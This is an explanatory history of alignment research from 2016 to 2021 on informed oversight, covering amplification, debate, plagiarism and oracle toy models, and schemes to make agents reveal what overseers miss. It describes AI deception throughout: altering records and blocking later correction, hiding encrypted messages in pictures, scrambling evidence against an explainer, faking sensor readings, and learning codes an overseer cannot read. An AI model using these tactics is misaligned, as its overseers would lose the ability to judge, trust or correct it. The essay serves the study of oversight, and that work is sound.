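# From Informed Oversight to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2016 to 2021

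## Background: training by reward, and overseers built from AI

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behavior. When a capable system produces an output, it can use information about that output that the person scoring it doesn't have. In that case, a high score doesn't show that the output is good. Between 2016 and 2021, Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who spent part of that period at the AI company OpenAI, tried several times, alone and with others, to define this problem precisely and say what would count as solving it. His attempts grew out of a plan for supervising AI systems with the help of other AI systems, and they are hard to follow without knowing that plan.

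### Training by reward

The AI models discussed here are large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a model by reward, a developer has it produce an output, such as an answer or a move in a game, and an overseer scores it. The overseer may be a person, a program, or a person working with programs. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Researchers usually call the model being trained the agent.

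The overseer affects the weights only through the score. If two outputs differ only in a way the overseer cannot see or does not understand, they get the same score, and training does not favour the better one. If the worse output looks better to the overseer, it gets the higher score and training favours it.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the example of an AI that runs a warehouse's logistics. Its developers train it on records of how well each week went. The AI can get good records by delivering on time or by altering the records. Suppose it alters them once, and the developers find out and add an entry to the training data that marks the episode as very bad. The AI may learn from that entry to leave the records alone, or it may learn to make sure that nobody can ever add such an entry again, because both lessons fit the data.

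*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) separated tasks by where the training score can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. But nobody can reliably judge an agent's decisions about economic policy or the security of a large computer network just by looking at them, and the results may take years to appear. Developers then tend to use a measurable proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and an agent that maximises reported satisfaction may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the general question as how to create agents that behave as their users intend, rather than agents that exploit a bug in the test environment.

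### Approval-directed agents

One of Christiano's early ideas was to have an agent choose actions a human would approve of, rather than pursue outcomes. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how a human named Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur makes the moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano expected the approval-directed design to fail less severely, because careless ratings from Hugh would lead to sloppy work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error from him.

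Hugh still has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can fix this by penalising a needless detour only slightly. If he rates it 0.995, taking the detour has a slightly higher expected rating than crossing.

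That repair works because Hugh knows more than Arthur. Suppose instead that Arthur has worked out that the bridge is weak, and Hugh would not work this out however long he thought about it. Hugh would rate the crossing highly, and Arthur predicts this and crosses. No adjustment to the scale helps, because Hugh does not know which action to mark down.

Relying on approval also limits how good the decisions can be. An action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so the pair do only as well as the weaker of the two. Safe decisions that are better than human ones require an overseer that is better than human.

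### Building the overseer from the agent

Christiano planned to build each overseer from the previous version of the agent. This plan was first called ALBA and later iterated amplification. At the start, the agent is weak and a human can judge it unaided. As it improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, and this team oversees the next version. In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared the arrangement to 20 people overseeing one person who is very slightly smarter than any of them. The hope is that by dividing up the work, the 20 can still judge that person's decisions.

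Christiano and his two co-authors sketched how this would go for a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A model could imitate human opinion on the matter, which may be poor, or learn from how transport systems turn out, at a delay of ten years. In an amplification step the human puts three smaller questions to copies of the current model:

1. How do the two designs compare in usefulness?
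2. How do they compare in total cost?
3. What risks or problems does each one have?

Suppose the copies answer that design A would carry more passengers, that it would cost a tenth more, and that its tunnel runs through ground likely to flood. The human chooses design B, judging that the risk of flooding outweighs the extra passengers. This is partly a value judgement, and nobody has written down a formula for it. The developer then trains the model on the original question paired with the final answer, so that the next version can give an answer of this quality without the subquestions. In the following round, the human consults copies of the improved version.

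In the paper's notation, H is the human, X is the current model, and Amplify^H(X) is the human working with several copies of X. Each round trains X to predict what Amplify^H(X) would answer. As X improves, so does the team, which gives X better answers to learn from in the next round. Even an inefficient team gives X something to learn, for example if ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone. Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gave the process its other common name. Distillation is the step in which the model learns to reproduce the team's answers. The post also noted the process's similarity to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved by playing against itself.

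The evidence for this was limited in 2018. Christiano and colleagues ran the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per problem, compared with tens of millions of examples for direct training. But the program was written to break up each problem, so the tests did not show whether people can break up real ones, as Christiano and colleagues point out. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages.

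### HCH and debate

If every round of amplification went perfectly, the model would come to resemble an enormous organisation of people. Christiano called this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human can question a machine that answers exactly as that same human would if he too had access to the machine. The human can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree. If each person asks three subquestions and the tree runs ten levels below the top, it holds 88,573 people.

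HCH is a definition that no one can run, but a real system can approximate it by imitating the human and his assistants or by maximising the score they give. Christiano said in 2016 that he did not know whether either approach would match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm, though he guessed that maximising a score probably could and imitation probably could not. If he was right, the more capable approach is the one that depends on an overseer who can tell good output from bad.

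Debate is a second way to strengthen the overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. For example, when asked where the judge should go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents selected as decisive, not everything relevant to the choice.

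Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For some questions, this can be proved. Suppose one agent states how many primes there are below a million, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent points out which. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a more general result. With perfect players, a judge capable only of fast ("polynomial-time") checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Given only a single answer and no debate, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

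Arguments outside mathematics rarely break down so neatly. One worry listed in the same paper is that a sophisticated argument may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano described a clever judge who knows no calculus overseeing a debate between two quantum physicists. He found this intimidating but could imagine it working. He also thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, because they rely on the same facts. Whether debate would work was still an open question in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl 2025) rested the case for a debate-trained research agent on four claims, including that doing well at the debate game implies being mostly honest. It also identified research problems that must be solved to make the sketch a convincing argument.

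### The price of refusing

Christiano held such schemes to a demanding standard he called competitiveness, which requires a safe system to cost only a little more and perform only a little worse than the unsafe system it replaces. His reason was that people who build AI cannot go slowly while others go fast. He told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there is a problem, but added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because people would still want to be richer next year. On AXRP he described an AI whose advice is unusually valuable and also unusually likely to end in catastrophe, both for reasons its user does not understand. Users who decline the advice leave that value for competitors to take, and the people willing to run the risk end up determining what happens.

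This is why Christiano was not satisfied with the most obvious safety rule, which is to reject anything you do not understand. In the 2018 interview, he gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it. Little is lost by rejecting one accelerator, but rejecting every proposal the overseer does not understand would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do. These are the areas where the AI understands more than its overseers, and that greater understanding is presumably why they wanted the AI.

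Not everyone accepts the standard. Irving and colleagues suggested that people may not want answers that no one can explain, and that waiting for safer agents would sacrifice little if the delay is acceptable. According to Christiano, others think it is enough to build an AI that can safely perform one "pivotal act", an action that greatly improves humanity's position, and such an act might not require reasoning beyond human understanding. If they are right, overseers can refuse many answers or actions without losing much. The disagreement is largely about how much delay the world would accept, and Christiano was working on the case where it would accept very little.

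### What an overseer can miss

An overseer that cannot simply refuse has to judge, and it can judge wrongly for different reasons. It may not have observed something, as when the warehouse's developers never saw the AI alter the delivery records. Better sensors and better-protected records help with that. Or it may have had all the information but lacked the time to check it, which is roughly the problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda Christiano co-wrote, called scalable oversight. A team of assistants helps with this because the copies can divide the reading among themselves.

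The hardest case is the one where the agent had an idea that the overseer never had. The overseer may hold the complete accelerator design and have a year to study it, and still score it wrongly because nobody on its side thinks to ask the question that matters. More hours do not reliably produce the missing idea, and assistants can divide up only the questions that someone knows to ask. In practice the cases run together, since an agent may use an idea of its own to keep an event out of the overseer's sight. But it is the missing idea that Christiano and his collaborators kept returning to, and they stated the problem in five forms:

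- 2016: informed oversight
- 2019: universality
- 2020: inaccessible information
- 2020 to 2021: training models to answer honestly
- December 2021: eliciting latent knowledge

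## The informed oversight problem as stated in 2016

Christiano began with a case in which training by reward works. In a post called "Adequate oversight", he asked what an overseer must know for an agent that simply pursues high scores to also do its honest best. He answered that the overseer must know everything the agent knows. In 2016 he and others worked out how easily that condition fails, even when the overseer is far more capable than the agent.

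### When the overseer knows enough

Suppose the overseer scores each output with its best estimate of how good the output is. The agent cannot see the score in advance, so it picks the output it expects to score highest. Whether the agent should also expect this output to be the best depends on how its knowledge compares with the overseer's.

A patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a mole is cancerous, and she is about to see a dermatologist who knows everything she knows and much more. The dermatologist may put the chance at 2 per cent or at 90 per cent, but on average the patient must expect an estimate of 30 per cent. If she expected a higher estimate on average, she would already have a reason to raise her own.

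Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations. Write U(y) for the true value of an output y, K_A for what the agent knows and K_B for what the overseer knows. The overseer's score is E[U(y) | K_B], the expected value of U(y) given K_B. If K_B includes everything in K_A, then

E[ E[U(y) | K_B] | K_A ] = E[U(y) | K_A].

The left side is the score the agent expects, and the right side is the agent's estimate of the output's value. The two are equal for every output, so an agent that maximises its expected score picks the same output as one that cares directly about U. It may still choose badly out of ignorance or slowness. But it never gains by choosing an output it has reason to think is worse, and in that sense its effort is in good faith.

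In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated a slightly weaker condition. The overseer's score must be an "efficient" estimate relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. The overseer may then be ignorant of many things, as long as the agent cannot use what it knows to exploit that ignorance.

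Both conditions concern knowledge, so even a clever overseer can fail to meet them. An apprentice might design a lock that also opens with a second key known only to him. The master locksmith who inspects it knows far more about locks than he does, but she does not know the shape of the second key and may not find it. The apprentice can therefore predict that her verdict will be too favourable.

An agent that does some thinking of its own is usually in the apprentice's position, unlike one that only carries out steps its overseer wrote down, because the process that produced an output is evidence about the output. Taylor argued that a smarter overseer is not enough for this reason, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never has.

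### The problem of March 2016

On 1 March 2016 Christiano published "The informed oversight problem", which turned this difficulty into a research question. It describes an agent A and an overseer B who interact as follows:

1. A receives an input x and produces an output y.
2. B examines x and y and gives a reward, B(x, y).
3. A training algorithm searches for a version of A that earns high rewards.

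The true value of the output is U(x, y). Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* quotes the goal as modifying this procedure so that the trained agent maximises U "to the best of A's ability". By this standard, oversight fails when A could have produced a better output, had reason to know that it was better, and received more reward for producing the worse one. If A writes a proof with a mistake that it had no means of noticing, oversight has not failed.

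U is a standard used to state the problem, and the developer cannot compute it. If B could compute U, it would give U as the reward and the problem would not arise.

Christiano assumed that B is smarter than A and better informed about the world, as iterated amplification is meant to ensure. This assumption isolates the difficulty, because a weak overseer can misjudge an output for many other reasons, such as not understanding the subject. If B surpasses A in general and still rewards the wrong outputs, the likely cause is something A learned while producing them.

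The developer may change how B computes the reward and may change A's architecture, for example so that A produces more than just the output. A narrower wording soon became common. Christiano put informed oversight first in *AI alignment topics*, a list of research directions he was interested in funding, and asked how to train an AI both to act and to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate it. This wording assumes a solution in which the agent supplies the missing knowledge, whereas the March statement requires only that the agent end up pursuing U.

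### Plagiarism

Christiano's main example was plagiarism. A has the use of a library and must write an original critical analysis of some topic, and B can read only a small fraction of the books when it decides on the reward. A needs only one book to copy from, but B has to compare the analysis with every book to rule out copying. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an honest analysis would earn 0.6, that a disguised copy of a better one looks as if it deserves 0.9, and that B opens 1,000 of the library's million books and gives 0 if it finds the source. The copy then escapes detection 999 times in 1,000 and earns about 0.899 on average, so training favours copying. B would have to catch more than a third of copies to reverse this. To recognise the copying, B needs only the title of the source, which A knows. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda,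 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a plagiarised novel rewritten so that a text search misses the copying, though a person with both books side by side would see it at once.

### A toy model with an oracle

In a real library B might get lucky or have a good index. Christiano therefore also gave a toy model from query complexity, a branch of computer science that measures a task's difficulty by the number of queries a program must make to a black box, called an oracle. A can produce an output that looks acceptable either by an honest search or by cheating. In a discussion under *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, he gave the cheating output as O(zxx), where O is the oracle and zxx is a string z followed by two copies of the input x.

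The exact rules and all the figures below are illustrative and are not Christiano's. They show how large the gap between A and B can be.

- The oracle O accepts any string of bits and returns 200 bits. The answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, but the same question always gets the same answer.
- The input x is ten bits long. A must find a 200-bit string y for which O(y) begins with x.
- The oracle has one flaw. If A picks any 80-bit string z and outputs y = O(zxx), then O(y) is certain to begin with x.
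- U is 1 if y meets the requirement and did not come from the flaw. Otherwise U is 0.

An honest agent tries one string after another. Each string has a one-half chance of matching x on each of the ten bits, so it succeeds with probability 1/1,024, and the search takes 1,024 queries on average. A cheating agent makes only one query.

| Task | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|
| A finds y by honest search | about 1,024 |
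| A produces y by cheating | 1 |
| B checks that O(y) begins with x | 1 |
| B searches for a hidden z | up to 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| B checks a z that A has revealed | 1 |

B can easily confirm that y meets the visible requirement, but y meets it whether or not A cheated. To find out whether A cheated, B has to search 2^80 possible strings for a z that yields y. Trying them all would take about 38 million years at a billion queries a second. Being smarter than A hardly helps B. Even if B can make a million times as many queries as an honest A needs, roughly a billion in total, its chance of finding z is about one in 10^15.

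B therefore has to give honest and cheating outputs the same reward. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for any y that meets the requirement, and A can make only 100 queries per problem. An honest A succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, so its average reward and average true value are both 0.09. A cheating A gets a reward of 1 every time, but its outputs have a true value of 0. Gradient descent moves the agent towards cheating, even if A never set out to deceive anyone. If B instead rewards only outputs it can tell are honest, it never gives a reward, and A learns nothing.

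B lacks only eighty bits, about ten characters of text. If A revealed them, B could confirm the cheating with a single query. But A has no reason to reveal them while its reward depends on B's good opinion of the output.

The model is harsher than most real tasks because the oracle has almost no structure for a clever overseer to exploit. It is also too easy in one respect, since B could announce beforehand which strings A must try and in what order, and an output with the flaw would almost certainly not be on the list. Taylor considered a similar repair for one of her own examples, in which B rewards A for generating its output in a provably random way, but noted that it does not seem to carry over to very different problems. Such repairs work only when B already knows in detail what honest work looks like, and nobody can write such a list for a novel or a medical research plan. Even with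 these reservations, no realistic advantage in intelligence guarantees that B can judge what A has made.

### Taylor's versions

Later the same month, Taylor published four more examples. In each, B is the stronger agent, but A can easily produce an output that is hard for B to check.

In the first, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many possible solutions, and its output is valuable if the grid can be completed from there. A works out a full solution but shows only part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions do not match the squares A has filled in, so B cannot use them to check whether A's partial grid can be completed.

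In the second, A draws pictures of cats, and B wants pictures without hidden messages. Taylor and colleagues later showed why B cannot check this. A can hide a message in the last binary digit of each number that encodes a colour, where changes make no visible difference to the picture. In an innocent picture, these digits would be random. If A encrypts the message with the public key of a third party, C, only someone with C's private key can read it, and to B it looks random too. B cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart and must give them the same score, so A gains nothing by leaving the messages out.

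The other two examples use a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard function in computer security, is thought to be one. In the first example, B wants a string of the form O(111x), where the input is three ones followed by some x. A can pick an x and compute the string, but B cannot tell it from any other string of the same length. In the second, B wants a string that does *not* have this form for any short x. A should produce random bits, but B cannot distinguish them from an O(111x) whose x is hidden.

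A comment on the copy of *Informed oversight* on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, pointed out that the four examples are not equally hard. With the Sudoku, A can justify its answer by showing the full solution, and with the string that should have the form O(111x), it can reveal x. An agent seeking a high score will do so. For the cat pictures and the random string, there is no short proof that the output is good. If the output is bad, there is a short proof of that, but giving it would lower A's score. According to the comment, real decisions have many arguments on both sides, so the question becomes how to get the agent to reveal the negative ones.

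This also helps sort Christiano's cases. The title of the source book proves plagiarism, and z proves cheating in the oracle model, but no comparable fact proves originality or honest search, so both cases belong with the harder pair. Any agent trained to win approval will volunteer evidence in its own favour, but it has no such incentive to reveal evidence against itself, which is why informed oversight is difficult.

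### MIRI's agenda

Some months later, informed oversight became one of eight topics in MIRI's agenda for machine learning. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for systems much more capable than those of 2016. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. By that standard, B cannot rely on A never noticing the flaw in the oracle.

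The agenda described informed oversight as the problem of training a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. It distinguished this from scalable oversight, where the difficulty is that human feedback is expensive. In informed oversight, feedback may be cheap and plentiful, but it may also be wrong because the system is complex and possibly deceptive. Collecting more scores from an overseer who does not know z does not help, because those scores also reward cheating.

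MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a written version of a talk by Taylor, arranged the dangers by how capable the system has to be. For simplicity, the talk used the example of a system that writes stories for a person to score, but noted that the output might in practice be a plan for curing cancers. A system much smarter than a human might manipulate or coerce the scorer. A less intelligent one might plagiarize. Even a system below human level might hide messages in its stories, because embedding a message can take polynomial time while finding it can take exponential time, which soon becomes infeasible. An overseer can therefore face this problem long before it has to oversee a system smarter than itself.

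Alongside informed oversight, the agenda included a topic called generalizable environmental goals, which is how to make a system pursue a goal in the world itself when training can reward it only for what sensors and people report. In the example from Taylor and colleagues, a developer wants a system to put a sandwich in a room. A camera watches the room, a scale weighs whatever is there, and a person presses a button on seeing food. The system could put a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. This strategy fits the training data as well as making a sandwich does. Adding more sensors makes the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues did not expect that to stop highly capable systems.

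It sketched another approach. Suppose the system has a model of the world in which each possible state of affairs is a long list of numbers. Let G be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich, for instance because the developer put one there while the system was watching. A function φ condenses each state S into a few important features, and the system receives the value

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

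so that a state is worth more the closer its features are to those of G. Everything depends on φ. If the developer chooses features that help predict future observations, the photograph probably ends up far from G, because moving the camera would expose it. But the system could also feed its own inputs from a virtual reality in which every future observation matches that of a real sandwich. The features might then be identical. The agenda's tentative answer was to require features that change slowly. Just before it enters the virtual reality, the system could still look around and see that there is no sandwich, so the features at that moment should be far from G, and slow features could not jump to G a moment later. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring, but had neither formalised nor tested it.

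In 2016 informed oversight and the sandwich case were separate topics. In informed oversight, the overseer sees the output but does not know how it was produced, while in the sandwich case the overseer has false evidence about the state of the world. In both, however, the system has information that the overseer lacks. A system that fakes a sandwich to satisfy the sensors has information about the photograph and the rock, just as a plagiarist knows which book he copied. Christiano's 2021 restatement started from sensors that can be fooled in this way.

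### Why Christiano ranked it first

Christiano called informed oversight the most serious open problem in his plan. Iterated amplification needs each trustworthy overseer to produce a trustworthy agent, which is then used to build the next overseer. This can fail in the oracle model, where an overseer that is trustworthy and smarter than the agent can still reward cheating. In the next round, the human then judges the cheating agent's successor with advice from assistants that the cheating agent supplied.

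He also suspected that the problem might be unavoidable for any method, and the obvious alternatives give this some support. One is to train the agent to imitate a trusted expert rather than to earn a score. A common technique at the time was to train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the agent's work from the expert's, and to reward the agent for fooling it. If the expert's pictures are all original and the agent copies, the discriminator has to recognise a copy, which is as hard for it as for any other overseer. In one respect it is worse off, because any information about how a picture was made would also reveal who made it. MIRI noted the same weakness, that an imitator can do very unhuman things to an image if they are too subtle for a less capable discriminator to notice.

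Another alternative is to watch the expert, infer his goal, and train the agent to achieve it. But the developer has to turn the inferred goal into a score for the agent's own outputs. If that score comes from a learned function that looks at the output, the function is effectively an overseer, and a plagiarised story can fool it as easily as it fools B. A goal defined over states of the world might avoid this problem, but the agent would then need a suitable model of the world, and the developer would face the same difficulties as in the sandwich example.

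The argument covers only methods that search for an agent by testing its outputs. MIRI was also seeking a general theory of how to design systems that reason reliably towards given objectives, and developers who understood an agent's reasoning from the start might not need to reconstruct it from the results. Christiano wanted to make the learning methods already in use safe, because he expected competitive pressure to favour whatever worked best. Those methods produced agents whose reasoning nobody had designed, so an overseer would have to find out, after training, what the agent had learned.

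## Attempts to solve informed oversight, 2016 to 2018

In the oracle model, A could settle B's doubts by revealing eighty bits, but it loses reward if it does. Most attempts to solve informed oversight aimed to get such information from the agent to the overseer. Christiano considered four approaches in a March 2016 post. Two examine the agent, and two reward it for explaining itself. William Saunders then proposed three more.

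### Examining the agent

The most direct approach is to build A from a class of models whose workings people can read. Some existed in 2016. In their review for MIRI's agenda, Taylor and colleagues cited both a method that produces short lists of rules for medical predictions and Bayesian networks, which set out how each variable depends on the others. If A were a list of fifty rules, B could read them all and look for one that copies.

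This approach was uncompetitive because the most capable models were neural networks, and nobody knew how to rewrite one as a short list of rules without losing most of its ability. If only part of the agent is readable, the overseer can still miss information it needs. Christiano's example was an agent that makes art and can look up other pictures in an external memory. The overseer can check which pictures the agent looked up, but if the agent memorised features of those pictures during training, that information is in its weights and doesn't appear in the record of lookups. Taylor added that seeing A's thoughts helps B only if B understands something about how A is built. She wanted a solution that would work for almost any architecture.

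Another approach is to leave A as it is and train a second model, C, to explain what A did. Researchers already had simple tools for this, such as a method in MIRI's review that approximates a model's decision with a short formula, so that a person can see which input features mattered most. For a plagiarised essay, this method might show which words in the assignment influenced A, but not which book A had memorised.

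C would have to learn to explain better from B's scores, and B can score only what C reports. If C names a source book, B compares it with the essay and rewards C. If C reports nothing, B cannot tell whether the essay is original or C missed the source. B therefore cannot train C to find what they both overlook.

Using C's reports to score A creates another problem. Suppose that in the oracle model A's internal record of its work still contains the string z. C can point to z, and B can confirm the cheating with one query. But a version of A that scrambles z so that C cannot recognise it now gets a higher score than one that leaves it readable. Gradient descent then favours the scrambling, so an explainer that works on the current agent can stop working once its reports affect what the agent learns.

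### Rewarding the agent for explaining

The agent already has the information, so Christiano also considered paying for it directly. A produces an output y together with a report r, and its reward is

B(y, r) + λ · Info(r).

Here B(y, r) is the overseer's opinion of the output after reading the report, Info(r) measures how informative the report is, and the weight λ sets how much the report counts.

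Christiano's example was an agent that should list its sources. If λ is small, the agent omits references that would make its work look less original. If λ is large, the agent produces derivative work, which has more sources to disclose. There may be no good value of λ in between, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose an original essay is worth 0.6 and its report is worth 0.1, since there is little to disclose. A derivative essay appears to be worth 0.9 if the agent hides its sources and 0.2 if the agent lists them, and the full list is worth 1.

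| What A produces | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay with report | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Derivative essay, sources hidden | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Derivative essay, sources listed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Below 0.7, hiding the sources pays best. Above 0.7, copying and confessing pays best. Original work never wins.

If the report on the original essay were instead worth 0.5, any λ between 0.6 and 0.8 would make original work the best choice. But to find that range, the developer must know how much A has to disclose in each case, which is what B was trying to learn. A comment under Taylor's Arbital page noted that if the agent both chooses the action and earns reward for information, it produces actions "optimized to be info-rich".

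It is also unclear what a report should contain. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a list of literary works would expose plagiarism, but would not reveal a message hidden in a picture or an offence nobody has thought of. They asked what kind of report would be open-ended enough to cover all of these.

Christiano's remaining idea was to separate the two incentives. The developer divides the agent into a part that writes the essay and a part that writes the report. Gradient descent trains the first part only on B's opinion of the essay, and the second only on the value of the report. Training then doesn't reward the essay-writing part for adding sources just so the report can disclose them, or penalize the report-writing part for revealing that the essay is a copy.

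But B's opinion of the essay still depends on the report, since the report would otherwise be pointless. The essay-writing part therefore gets more reward when the report-writing part fails, so it can learn to copy in a way that leaves few traces for the other part to find, just as A could learn to scramble z. Separate gradients move the conflict from within a single reward to between two parts of the agent. The scheme works only if the report-writing part still reveals the copying, which the training doesn't guarantee.

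### Large penalties for rare detections

In *Improbable Oversight*, Saunders accepted that B would usually miss the cheating and proposed that B make up for this by imposing a very large penalty when it did catch it. The idea is old in criminal justice, and he quoted Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

Suppose A gains 1 each time it cheats and B catches it once in 1,000 times. If the penalty is P, cheating earns on average

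0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × P.

This is negative when P exceeds 999. An agent that can earn 0 by doing nothing then does better by doing nothing than by cheating, and better still by doing honest work.

B has to detect the offence with some probability above zero, so Saunders had B draw a piece of advice at random from a fixed set and use it to examine the output. In the oracle model, the advice is a string, and B tests whether it is the hidden z. With 80-bit strings, B has a 1 in 2^80 chance of guessing correctly, so the penalty has to exceed about 1.2 × 10^24. For plagiarism, the advice is a set of books from the library, and Saunders assumed that B recognises the copying if it draws exactly the set A copied from. A library of a million books has 2^1,000,000 possible sets, so B would need a penalty about 300,000 digits long to rely on that guarantee alone. If B knew that A copied from only one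 book, it could draw single books, and a penalty of a million would be enough.

Saunders's two main assumptions were that the developer can describe a set of advice that always contains at least one item exposing the concealment, and that the agent correctly models the new reward scheme.

The second assumption is demanding for agents trained by gradient descent, which learn from the rewards they receive. If cheating is detected one time in 1,000, an agent that cheats 100,000 times is penalized about 100 times and can learn from it. With a detection rate of one in 2^80, the agent would in practice never be penalized, and its training would be the same as if there were no penalty. The scheme can then deter the agent only if the agent already understands the rule and acts on it.

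Penalties this large also make even rare false alarms harmful. If B wrongly condemned one in 10^20 honest outputs, a penalty of 1.2 × 10^24 would still impose an average penalty of 12,000 on honest work. Saunders noted a related danger in using all strings up to some length as advice. A few might be strange enough to lead B to conclude that every safe action is forbidden.

He gave most attention to an agent that does not know whether it is breaking the rules. A may not have time to read the whole library, so its essay may happen to resemble a book it has never opened. Suppose B opens 1,000 of a million books and the penalty for detected plagiarism is 1,000. An essay on an obscure blog post has a 1 per cent chance of resembling one book, so A's expected penalty is 0.01. An essay on Shakespeare has the same chance of accidental plagiarism, but it would then resemble 50 books. B would be about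 50 times as likely to notice, so the expected penalty is about 0.5. A therefore writes about the blog post, even if readers would value the Shakespeare essay more. A also learns to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes B's work harder.

Saunders suggested dividing the penalty by the chance of detection for each output. The blog essay would carry a penalty of 1,000 and the Shakespeare essay about 20. The average penalty for each would then be 0.01, and A would care only about the probability of breaking a rule. But B would have to know how many books could have exposed the essay, which Saunders called unrealistic. If B used an estimate of the chance of detection that was certain to be too low, the penalty would be larger than necessary. This would still deter known offences, but it would remove only part of the excessive caution.

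Saunders proposed extending the method beyond plagiarism by forbidding any action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appears. In a milder version, A may attach its own report, and B penalises A only if another explanation would make the action look worse than the report does. This gives A a reason to volunteer evidence against itself, which a reward for looking good would not. B could get advice by looking at randomly chosen locations in a record of A's memory. That works if the memory contains the evidence and B can recognise it, so the scheme again depends on being able to interpret the agent's internals.

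### Paying for each explanation once

In 2017 Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* returned to the idea of rewarding A for explaining its actions. In Christiano's scheme, A earns the same reward each time it makes the same confession, so it can keep copying and confessing. Saunders proposed that B remember earlier explanations and reward only new information. B would also score each action using everything it had already learned, but before reading the explanation that comes with that action.

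Suppose a deceptive output appears to be worth 0.9 but is really worth 0.1, honest work is worth 0.6, and B adds 0.5 to A's reward for an explanation it has not heard before. The first time A uses the trick, it receives 1.4 if it explains the trick and only 0.9 if it keeps it secret, so it explains. The second time, B recognises the trick and gives A 0.1, with nothing for the explanation, so A does better with honest work.

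This works only if the agent treats each episode separately. With the same numbers, an agent that keeps the secret for ten episodes earns 9. One that explains the trick in the first episode and then works honestly earns 1.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.8. An agent that cared about its total reward would therefore keep the secret. Saunders specified that each action is a separate episode, so that training gives the agent no reason to sacrifice reward now for reward later.

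An explanation also has to teach B about more than one case. If A confesses to copying one book and B learns only to recognise that book, A can move on to the next, and a library of a million books offers a million such payments. B has to learn something general, such as which signs in a record of A's computation accompany copying. Saunders listed three reservations:

- Learning to explain becomes much harder, since A earns a high reward only once for each type of explanation and may need to explain it unusually well.
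- A may be able to carry out a trick before it can explain the trick. In the meantime it is misaligned, and B cannot detect this.
- The method does not help with deceptive actions that have no explanation of a general kind.

The delay is the most troubling of these for a very capable agent. The scheme removes deception only after B has rewarded it at least once, and possibly many times. That may be acceptable for plagiarised essays, but a single deceptive action by an agent running a power grid could do harm that later training cannot undo.

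### A proposed experiment

In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders described a way to study the problem with real neural networks. The agent receives data and must produce a censored copy that is as close as possible to the original but gives no clue to one sensitive variable, such as the patient's sex in medical records. The overseer sees the censored records and the sex of half the patients. It then tries to predict the sex of the other half, and the agent gets a higher reward when the overseer fails.

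The developer also rewards the agent for hiding the sensitive information in the records in a form that the agent's own decoding network can recover. Ordinary training can improve the censored records and the decoder together, but the agent has no such direct access to the overseer's methods. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that its decoder could read easily but that would be hard for the overseer to read.

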